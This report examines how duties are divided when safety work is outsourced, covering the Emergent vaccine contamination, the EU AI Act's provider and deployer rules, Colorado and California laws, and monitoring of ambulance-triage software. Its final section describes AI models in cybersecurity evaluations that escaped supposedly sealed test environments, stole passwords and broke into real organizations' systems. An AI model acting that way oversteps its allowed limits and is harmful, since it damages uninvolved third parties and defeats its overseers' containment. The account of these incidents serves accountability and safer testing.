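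Early in February 2021, J&J's quality staff asked several times to visit the plant before an FDA visit, and Emergent's head of quality there refused. Emergent may have been within its rights, since the contract required both sides to agree on visit dates, unless the quality agreement gave J&J broader rights to visit. On February 11, about an hour before the FDA's inspectors began their tour, Emergent employees removed tags warning of a possible quality problem from two containers of J&J's vaccine material. Employees put the tags back that evening. A consultant working for Emergent wrote that the purpose seemed to be "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

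On March 5, J&J got an abnormal test result for a batch that Emergent had made in February. Further tests showed that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated the batch. A J&J representative told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Emergent's staff had not been decontaminating or disposing of waste properly. Emergent told AstraZeneca and the government about the contamination on March 26, three weeks after the abnormal result.

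The spoiled material would have made about 15 million doses, according to PharmTech's *Emergent BioSolutions Hit with FDA Form 483*. The FDA told J&J to take over production of its vaccine material at the plant, and two weeks later, on April 16, production stopped altogether. After an inspection that month, the FDA wrote in its *Inspectional Observations* (2021) that there was "no assurance" that other batches had escaped contamination. Emergent replied in its *Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021) that it had tested every batch from the plant and found the problem in only one, which had never left its control. The FDA later released about 180 million doses that Emergent had made before the shutdown, so Emergent was probably right that most of its stock was safe.

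The waste was still enormous. Congressional staff counted nearly 400 million lost doses by May 2022. That August, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) added 135 million, bringing the total to over 525 million. KFF Health News' *Emergent factory hid vaccine troubles from FDA, congressional report finds* reported that Emergent called the earlier figure inaccurate. The total includes batches that Emergent abandoned partway through and about 60 million AstraZeneca doses that expired in quarantine, so it measures all the waste at the plant, not just contaminated vaccine.

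J&J ended the contract in 2022. Emergent said J&J owed it $420 million for pulling out, J&J brought its own claim, and J&J eventually paid $50 million to settle, according to Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson pays $50M to resolve its ugly divorce*. The settlement covered both the contamination and the end of a five-year deal, so it is weak evidence of who was to blame for the contamination.

Neither company could have had much doubt about whose job the cleaning was. J&J also did much of what an owner is supposed to do. Its auditors found the relevant weaknesses nine months before the contamination, and its testing caught the bad batch. But J&J accepted a plan to fix the faults and let production begin before Emergent had fixed them. A clause barring production until J&J confirmed the repairs would have helped, although J&J would have been under great pressure to waive it during a pandemic.

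The other gap was between the two customers. J&J and AstraZeneca each had an agreement with Emergent, but the danger to each came from the other's virus. J&J's contract barred its auditors from the areas where they might have seen how Emergent handled AstraZeneca's material. Customers of a cloud host or model developer are in a similar position, since each can ask about its own service but has no right to see what the supplier does for other customers.

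### When an AI system writes the documents

Some manufacturers now use AI to write the documents that the rules require. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. Purolea had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, but it had not adequately reviewed these documents. It had also sold drugs without first validating its production process, which means showing that the process reliably gives the intended product. When the inspectors raised this, Purolea replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

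The FDA did not accept this as an excuse. If Purolea starts making drugs again, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose. The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). It was also the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying on AI improperly in its manufacturing duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026).

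Purolea is a poor test of what careful firms can do with AI, because the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. But the FDA's reasoning would also apply to a better-run company. The agency treated the AI agent much as it treats a contract factory, where a manufacturer may hand off the work but is still responsible for it. A contract factory is also responsible to the FDA, however, whereas the agency addressed this letter to Purolea alone. That left one responsible party, when an outsourced task would normally have two.

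### A responsibility table for the ambulance service

The FDA lets the parties set out their duties in a chart, and the same format would suit the ambulance software. The table below is a draft chart that the developer, the cloud host, the vendor and the ambulance service might sign if all four were willing.

| Task | Who performs it | Who approves it | Who must be told | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
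| Test the software on past emergency calls before first use | Vendor | Ambulance service | Call handlers and dispatchers | Error rates for each type of emergency, with the model version |
| Test each new model version on emergency calls | Developer | Vendor | Host and ambulance service | Results for the old and new versions |
| Change the vendor's instructions or ranking rules | Vendor | Ambulance service | Call handlers and dispatchers | Dated copies of the old and new text |
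| Use the software for something new, such as hospital transfers | Ambulance service | Vendor | Dispatchers | Written request and test results |
| Compare the rankings with what crews found | Ambulance service | Its medical director | Vendor, every week | Each call's ranking beside the crew's finding |
| Check stored prompts and outputs for dangerous rankings | Cloud host | Vendor | Ambulance service, the same day | Log of calls checked and errors found |
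| Go back to ranking calls by hand | Shift supervisor at the ambulance service | Nobody | Vendor, within an hour | Time and reason |
| Find the cause of a wrong ranking | Vendor, with help from the host and developer | Ambulance service | Host and developer | Investigation report |
| Tell a patient or family about a harmful error | Ambulance service | Its medical director | Vendor | Note in the patient's file |
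| Inspect the developer's test records | Auditor hired by the ambulance service | Nobody | Vendor and host | Audit report and the developer's reply |

The agreement deliberately requires nobody's approval for switching to ranking by hand, because a supervisor who suspects that the software is missing heart attacks shouldn't have to wait for permission to stop using it.

In drug manufacturing, the law stops a factory from blaming the owner for leaking seals while it keeps the line running. The four parties may have no such law, so they would also need to add a sentence below the table stating that none of them may keep running a part of the system that it knows is unsafe just because the repair is someone else's job.

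Several of these rows would be hard to get anyone to accept. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses will not want to test every version on emergency calls. It may have no staff who understand such calls, and a written result showing that the new version handles breathlessness badly could be used against it in court. It would probably be better for the vendor to do the testing, provided it gets the new version early enough.

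The host would object to checking rankings for danger because its staff are not clinicians, and the ambulance service may not want strangers reading its calls. The best answer may be to delete the row. The host doesn't know what the crews found when they arrived, so it would miss most of the errors that matter, and the ambulance service might check less carefully if it believed the host was checking too.

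The developer would resist opening its test records to an auditor hired by an organization it has no contract with, and it could reasonably cite trade secrets. An independent auditor who reported only conclusions might be acceptable. The vendor would hesitate to let the ambulance service approve every change to its instructions, since its other customers might each want something different.

The ambulance service is the obvious party to assign the comparison with crews' findings, because only it has the findings, but it might well agree to the task and then fall months behind. The comparison takes staff time from a service that is already short of crews, and it produces a dated list of mistakes that a bereaved family's lawyer would want to see. The owner in the FDA's scenario similarly had a written audit schedule but never visited the laboratory.

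## Duties that the law attaches to a role

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to roles, and an organization's role depends on what it does with an AI system, whatever role its contracts give it. The ambulance service and its suppliers therefore have less choice about these duties than about the responsibility table, which they could sign, rewrite or refuse.

The heaviest duties fall on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. Annex III of the Act lists setting priorities for emergency calls as a high-risk use, so the system in the ambulance case is high-risk. The vendor is its provider, and the ambulance service is its deployer. The cloud host and the developer supply parts of the system but have neither role.

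Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of Article 16, which lists the provider's obligations. The first is to make the system meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements, before selling it.

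### Three ways to become the provider

A party that didn't build a high-risk system can still become its provider. The EU amended the relevant article in July 2026, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text.

One way for an organization to become the provider of a high-risk system is to put its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market. An ambulance service that relabeled a vendor's high-risk software and offered it to neighboring services as its own would become the provider.

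Another is to make a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk afterwards. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The remaining way to become a provider is to give a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a shift supervisor at an ambulance service might have a general-purpose chatbot rank calls while the usual software is down. Schnurr thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably count as changing its purpose. If so, the supervisor's decision would make the ambulance service the provider of a high-risk system.

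Only the rule on rebranding mentions contracts. It applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated", which lawyers could read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the rebranding firm answers to regulators as the provider, and its contract determines only who does the work and who pays. On the broad reading, the original provider can keep the legal obligations even though the product carries the rebranding firm's name. The American and international rules for clinical trials differ in much the same way.

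The broad reading at least gives the phrase some legal effect, since a firm needs no permission from Article 25 to pay another firm to carry out tests. But it fits badly with the next paragraph of the article, under which the original provider stops being the provider once somebody rebrands the system. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a firm that rebrands a system should probably assume that regulators will hold it responsible.

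The rules on substantial modification and new purposes have no such phrase. An ambulance service that makes a substantial modification can hire the vendor to do the paperwork, but a contract can't make the vendor the provider again.

### What the original provider still owes

Once another party becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for "that specific AI system". If one of forty ambulance services modifies its copy of the software, the vendor remains the provider for the other thirty-nine.

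Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a new provider replaces the old one. In drug manufacturing, by contrast, the FDA can cite both the factory and the product's owner for the same leaking seal. Replacing the provider makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but it can move the duties from a firm that understands the system to one that doesn't.

The Act tries to make up for this by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this cooperation includes, where relevant, giving the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and providing technical access for testing. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets.

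The original provider does not have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception cancels the whole paragraph of the law in which it appears, including the part that relieves the original provider of its role. But the rest of the exception mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so the legislators presumably meant to cancel only those.

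The exception also doesn't cover the ambulance vendor, because its product was high-risk from the start. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can use the exception, since its product becomes high-risk only when a customer gives it a high-risk purpose.

### The written agreement with suppliers

The vendor built its own product on the developer's model, so it didn't take over anyone's high-risk system. Article 25(4) covers its relationship with the developer and the host. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

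The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added AI models to that list by name. It also made breaches of Article 25(2), on cooperation, and Article 25(4) punishable in the same penalty category as breaches of a provider's main obligations. The maximum fine in that category is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Before the amendment, a developer that ignored its customers' requests for information would have risked much less.

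Like a quality agreement, the agreement required by Article 25(4) is a compulsory document about safety, but it covers less. It must specify what the supplier gives the provider, but it need not specify who monitors for faults or who turns the system off. It also gives the deployer no rights, so the ambulance service can't use Article 25(4) to demand the developer's test results and has to rely on the vendor having asked for them.

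Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement. This exempts a volunteer who publishes a small program for cleaning up call transcripts. A company that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download isn't exempt, even though thousands of firms may use the model without ever contacting the company. Perhaps the licence could serve as the written agreement if it came with enough documentation, but the article doesn't provide for that.

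Long supply chains are a further problem because Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and each supplier. Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the provider. In a bilateral arrangement, the ambulance vendor would make separate agreements with the host and the developer. In a sequential one, it would make an agreement only with the host, which would get the necessary information from the developer and pass it on. Schnurr prefers the sequential arrangement because a vendor can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. He concedes that the article mostly doesn't address what suppliers owe one another further up the chain.

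European medicines inspectors sometimes accept a chain of contracts, but only if the company at the end can read every contract. Schnurr's arrangement has no such requirement, so the ambulance vendor would have to trust the host's account of what the developer had promised.

Schnurr also wants to limit what a provider can ask for. The provider should have to tie each request to a specific obligation, and could ask for more about the parts that most affect the system's risks. The ambulance vendor could then ask a good deal about the language model but very little about the software that displays the results. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check secrets too sensitive to give a customer. He also suggests sending them to a regulator, but notes that Article 25(4) frames the supplier's duty as a duty to the provider.

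### What the deployer owes

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the ambulance service's own duties. The service must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it. If the service controls the input data, it must keep that data relevant and representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents.

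If the service has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the vendor and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Public authorities must not use a system if they find it is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems. For uses listed in Annex III, deployers must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A recorded notice would presumably be better than having a call handler explain this to a caller with chest pain.

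Much of this depends on the instructions that the provider writes. The vendor could require a clinician to check every ranking before a crew leaves. A busy ambulance service couldn't do that, so it would break the rules immediately, and the vendor could blame the service when something went wrong. The Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, which should discourage impossible instructions. But the service would do better to read the instructions before it buys the software and refuse any that it can't follow.

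### What model developers owe the firms that build on them

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for firms that intend to build the models into AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation should give those firms a good understanding of what the models can and can't do.

The Act's minimum list for this documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include test results for particular subjects, so the ambulance vendor might receive every item on the list without learning how well the model handles reports of breathlessness. The industry's code of practice contains a documentation template, which Schnurr calls a natural starting point for agreements under Article 25(4). He adds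 that high-risk uses may require more, because the template has to suit every kind of model.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 25(4) still requires an exempt developer to make a written agreement with each provider that uses its model in a high-risk system, which is probably more work than preparing one standard document for everyone.

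A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification, at one third of that used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. Above the threshold, the firm must document its modification but not the whole model.

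### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Very little of Articles 25 and 26 binds anyone yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendment softened |
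| 2 August 2025 | Model developers' duties, including documentation for firms that build on their models; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 16, 25 and 26 for uses on the Annex III list, including emergency calls |
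| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported in August that the Commission and national authorities had begun enforcement. So the ambulance vendor can expect general documentation from its developer, but it can't yet demand a written agreement under Article 25(4).

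The law makes a further concession for older systems. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor with a finished product therefore has a good reason to sell a copy by 1 December 2027. The concession is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but a public ambulance service with older software may have two more years.

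It isn't clear how the concession applies to a product built on someone else's model. If the developer replaces the model, the rankings may change a good deal even if the vendor's code stays the same. A regulator could reasonably call that a significant change in design, and the vendor would then lose the concession because of the developer's decision.

### When the ambulance service fine-tunes the model

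If the service retrains the vendor's system on its own past calls (fine-tuning) because the software handles the local dialect poorly, the service could become the provider of the model, the ranking system, both or neither.

The model almost certainly falls below the computing threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a single pass through a million transcripts of a thousand tokens each would take about 6 × 10^20 operations. If the developer used 10^25 operations to train the original model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than 5,000 times as much.

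The ranking system is different because whether a modification is substantial depends on what the change does and what the vendor planned, so a small amount of training can be enough. If the vendor's conformity assessment allowed for customers to retrain the system on local calls within limits it had tested, the service would remain a deployer. If the vendor did not plan for this and the retraining affects accuracy, the service would probably become the provider.

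The service would then have to meet every obligation in Article 16, though it may well employ no one who has trained a model. The vendor would have to give it documentation and access for testing. But the vendor's agreements with the host and the developer concern the vendor's own compliance, so the service would need new agreements.

This gives the vendor a reason not to plan for fine-tuning. Planning for it requires more testing, and if the vendor leaves it out, a customer that fine-tunes the system anyway takes over the provider's duties. The service could protect itself by asking the vendor to do the retraining, because the vendor would then be making the modification and would most likely remain the provider.

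### When the model's terms forbid high-risk use

A developer's terms might prohibit using its model to handle emergency calls. A vendor that uses the model anyway is still the provider and still owes the ambulance service a compliant system. It has also broken its contract with the developer and could lose access to the model.

Whether the developer owes the vendor any help is less clear. Article 25(2), which concerns systems that pass from one provider to another, makes an exception for companies that rule out high-risk use. Article 25(4), which covers suppliers, has no such exception. As worded, it requires a developer whose model ends up in a high-risk system to make a written agreement, even if the developer banned that use.

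Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to opt out of their duties by clearly ruling out high-risk use. He would still hold a supplier to those duties if it had a contract concerning the high-risk system and if its behavior or the circumstances showed that it knew about and accepted the use. A developer therefore couldn't avoid its duties by forbidding medical use in its terms while its sales staff sought hospitals as customers. This is a proposed interpretation of the Act, and regulators may not adopt it.

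Schnurr wrote the analysis in June 2026 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the series or gave input. They are not responsible for its contents, and Schnurr presents the views as his own. However, Microsoft rents out other developers' models and would have less work to do under a narrow reading of Article 25(4).

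There is still a good argument for an opt-out. Without one, a supplier could acquire duties through a customer's breach of contract, and cautious suppliers might stop serving anyone in medicine. The risk is that every large developer will add the same opt-out to its terms. Schnurr expects competition to help, because firms building high-risk systems will prefer suppliers that support them, but this is less reassuring in a market where a few companies hold most of the relationships.

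Article 26 does not require the ambulance service to read the developer's terms, but the service should still ask about them. It could require the vendor to promise in writing that the terms of every model in the product allow this use.

### When an agent calls a web service

Some AI systems are agents that choose and carry out their own steps, often using outside services. The ambulance software might look up road closures on a public traffic website and rank a call lower because a crew can't get there quickly. The website's owner would not know that the page affects who gets an ambulance.

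On a literal reading of Article 25(4), the website supplies a service that a high-risk system uses, so its owner should have a written agreement with the vendor. The open-source exception doesn't cover a website that is free to use but has no open-source licence. The owner has never heard of the vendor, but from December 2027 could in theory be fined for not having this agreement.

No sensible regulator would impose that fine. Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This seems right for the website, but it would also excuse the developer in the ambulance case if its only contract is with the cloud host. Schnurr relies on the host to get what the vendor needs from the developer, which works only if the host's contract with the developer requires the developer to help.

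The vendor remains responsible for the ranking, whatever happens to the website's owner. It could restrict the agent to services it has agreements with, or test what the agent does when a website provides wrong information or none. Splitting the product into several agents probably wouldn't reduce the vendor's duties. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover connected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

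### Guidance still to come

The European Commission could settle many of these questions. In May 2026, after various delays (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines help a firm work out whether its system is high-risk, but how to divide the duties is a separate subject.

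*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists two sets of guidelines as still planned, one on responsibilities along the value chain and one on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, was still working on both. The Act also allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and suppliers. By early December 2026, none of these documents appeared to be out.

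Firms can't easily wait for the high-risk rules. Schnurr notes that companies building on other firms' systems are already asking their suppliers what help they will get with those rules. A contract a vendor signs now may well still be running in December 2027.

### Colorado's two laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 25. Colorado came closest to a general state law with a 2024 act that gave separate duties to developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado scales back AI law with targeted implications for health care* (2026) explains that both had to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The act also called for impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

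None of this took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. The governor signed a replacement on May 14. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care. Its "developers" include companies that sell such tools, so the ambulance vendor would count as one. A developer must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and give them instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell them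 about important updates, and say so if it withholds information they need to comply.

Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's part in it within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Both developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

Colorado handles two of the hard cases more neatly than the EU does. A company that makes a component isn't a developer if someone builds the component into a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge, so the traffic website would have no duties. But this gives companies a reason not to ask what their customers are doing. Fine-tuning makes someone a developer only if it materially changes the tool's use, so an ambulance service that retrained its software for the same job would remain a deployer.

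The law also requires courts in discrimination cases to decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. Neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other. However, a contract can still protect a developer that gave the required information from liability for uses it never intended or agreed to.

Enforcement of the new duties may be modest. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that the office considers fixable. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

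The ambulance service would gain almost nothing from the law, which exempts health-care organizations covered by the federal patient-privacy law from its main duties, along with contractors that handle patient data for them. An ambulance service that bills insurers electronically is normally exempt, and its vendor would be too, as one of those contractors. The service would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology, but the vendor would owe it no documentation. If the service used AI to rank applicants for paramedic jobs, the main duties would apply, because the exemption doesn't cover employment.

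### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies only to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. With each new model, these developers must publish a report stating its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

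A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One late ambulance caused by ranking software falls far below that threshold. SB 53 imposes no duties on vendors or deployers and gives them no right to ask the developer for anything. However, a vendor can read the published report and learn whether the restrictions rule out medical use before it builds the product.

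## Monitoring: who watches, and what each party can see

The EU and Colorado laws both call for monitoring an AI system once it is in use. An ambulance service could satisfy such a rule on paper by having a clerk glance at a dashboard every Friday. But to notice that the system has ranked a series of strokes badly, someone has to check the right records, and someone else has to make sure those checks happen.

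### Monitoring, oversight and audit

The ICH guideline for clinical trials, published by the European Medicines Agency, treats monitoring, oversight and audit as separate jobs. Monitoring (section 3.11) means checking sites while the trial runs, and the people who do it should not be involved in treating patients there. The sponsor writes a monitoring plan that sets out what each party will do, by what methods and why. The plan also has to cover important work done away from the sites, for example in a central laboratory.

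Oversight (section 3.9) means making sure that the trial as a whole protects its participants and gives reliable results. Monitoring is one way to do this, but the sponsor also has to choose its contractors well, decide which departures from the protocol count as important, and get problems to someone who can act on them. In the ceftobiprole trials, the monitor did the job properly and advised against including a doctor, but the doctor joined the trial anyway, which was a failure of oversight.

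An audit examines whether the sponsor's procedures are good enough to keep the trial within the rules. Auditors must be independent of whatever they audit, and their work is separate from routine monitoring. To protect that independence, the guideline tells regulators not to request audit reports routinely, though they may do so if they suspect a serious breach or during legal proceedings.

At the ambulance service, a clinician could monitor the rankings by comparing each one with what the crew found. The medical director would oversee this by checking that the comparison happens every week and that somebody acts on it. An outside auditor would examine whether the comparison can catch the errors that matter, and might find that it leaves out every call ranked so low that no crew went. The worst mistakes would be among those calls, and someone would have to trace patients through hospital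 records to find them.

The guideline also recommends setting acceptable ranges beforehand, where relevant, and looking for a systemic cause when results fall outside them. The ambulance service and its vendor could agree that the vendor must investigate if, in any month, more than 5% of confirmed strokes get a low priority. Without an agreed figure, they would have to argue after a patient had died about whether the month's results were bad enough to investigate.

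### What each party can see

A developer that serves its model directly sees the requests and the model's answers. It could notice that the model had begun refusing to rank calls about overdoses, perhaps across several customers at once. But it would not learn that a caller's "sprained ankle" was a broken hip, because nobody sends it the crew's findings. If the vendor goes through a cloud host, the developer may not see the requests either.

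The ambulance service might learn from the crews' findings that rankings got worse in March. The cause could be a new model version, an edit to the vendor's instructions, or a new call handler who types in abbreviations. The service can identify the call handler, but it depends on the vendor to tell it about changes to the model or the instructions.

The vendor sees the requests and the rankings, and could see the outcomes if its customers sent them. It is also the only party that could easily compare customers. Suppose each ambulance service gets 50 stroke calls a month and the software normally gives 4% of them too low a priority, so a service expects two such errors. If an update doubles the error rate, the service would see about four. Even at the old rate, it would see four or more in about one month in seven by chance, so it has little reason to complain. A vendor that pooled the results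 of forty services would expect 80 errors and see about 160, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. The ICH guideline calls this kind of analysis centralised monitoring and recommends it for finding systemic problems and problems at a single site.

Privacy terms can remove what little the developer sees. Emergency callers describe overdoses and miscarriages, so a vendor has good reason to want a contract that bars both the host and the developer from keeping the text. But the developer then could not look up the request that produced a fatal ranking or search for similar ones.

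A no-retention clause probably hinders the developer's monitoring for wrong rankings less than it seems to, because the developer could not have recognized a wrong ranking without knowing the outcome. The vendor can make up for most of the lost information by keeping its own record of the exact text sent, the ranking returned, the time and the model version. It could then give the developer a few examples with the names removed. The clause does more damage if nobody downstream keeps a record either.

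### Who must monitor under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the provider of a high-risk system. The ambulance vendor would have to collect and analyze data on the software's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It would have to describe this process in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Where relevant, the analysis would also have to cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

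Under Article 26, the ambulance service must monitor the software as the vendor's instructions describe and, where relevant, give the vendor information for the vendor's own monitoring. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The service and the vendor must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, says otherwise.

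Both parties could perform these duties and still not discover a misranked stroke. The software's log contains the ranking, while the crew's finding is in the patient's record, and the Act doesn't require anyone to compare the two. Article 72 allows for data from deployers but doesn't specify which data or how often. A service could therefore report crashes and error messages but nothing about patients, and believe it had met its duty. The vendor can prevent this by writing the weekly comparison into its instructions and its contract. The parties should probably also keep the logs for longer than six months, because a family may not complain until after an inquest.

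The cloud host and the developer have no duties under Article 72. But monitoring is part of complying with the Act, so the vendor's written agreements under Article 25(4) should cover it. Once that article applies, the vendor could reasonably ask the host to record which model version answered each request, and ask the developer to pass on failures it discovers after release. The vendor might also ask for continued access to an old version, to rerun last month's calls and see whether the model has changed.

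### The tests that reached real organizations

In 2026, two firms missed a serious failure for months, even though they had far better records than the ambulance service and its suppliers. Before releasing each new model, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests how well the model can break into computers, partly to design safeguards against misuse. Some of these tests come from Irregular, a vendor that builds simulated computer networks for several AI developers.

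In these tests, a model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. Safety therefore depended heavily on sealing off the test machines.

Anthropic told the models in its cybersecurity evaluations that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". While looking for their fictional targets, models found real organizations and broke into their systems, mostly by exploiting basic weaknesses. In the most serious case, a model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred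 rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later finds first |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models escaped a test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face |
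| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing its own records and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | It has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies Irregular and the affected organizations, but fails to reach one of them |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI's models also reached a real website from its test environment |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
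| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
| August 31 | Anthropic publishes rules for outside testers |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident and revises its explanation |

The first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. Six of those runs led to intrusions. Four of the six were into the same organization and counted as one incident, for a total of three incidents. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was still doing its own investigation at the end of July.

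The first review had missed a set of records, including those of the January incident. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. By then Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

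Failures this rare are hard to find by sampling, which was how Anthropic had generally reviewed its test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The sample would have needed more than 15,000 runs for an even chance.

### What neither firm checked

Nobody tested every route to the internet before the test runs began or watched the logs during them, and neither firm read the transcripts or network records closely enough afterwards. According to Anthropic's July report, neither firm knew about the open connection until that month, so it went unnoticed for about six months.

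Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on August 14, explains that the company normally checks that a fictional target doesn't share its name with a real one. In this case the check missed a little-known web domain. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. But Anthropic acknowledges that the instructions set no limits on where else a model could look.

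Irregular gives several reasons the problem was hard to spot. Developers usually want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The intrusions happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitors also flag nearly everything in these tests, because the model is supposed to carry out attacks.

These difficulties make it hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but they matter less for detecting the fault that caused the trouble. If a machine is supposed to have no internet access, any traffic to an outside website is a sign of a problem, and an engineer can set an alarm for it without understanding the attack.

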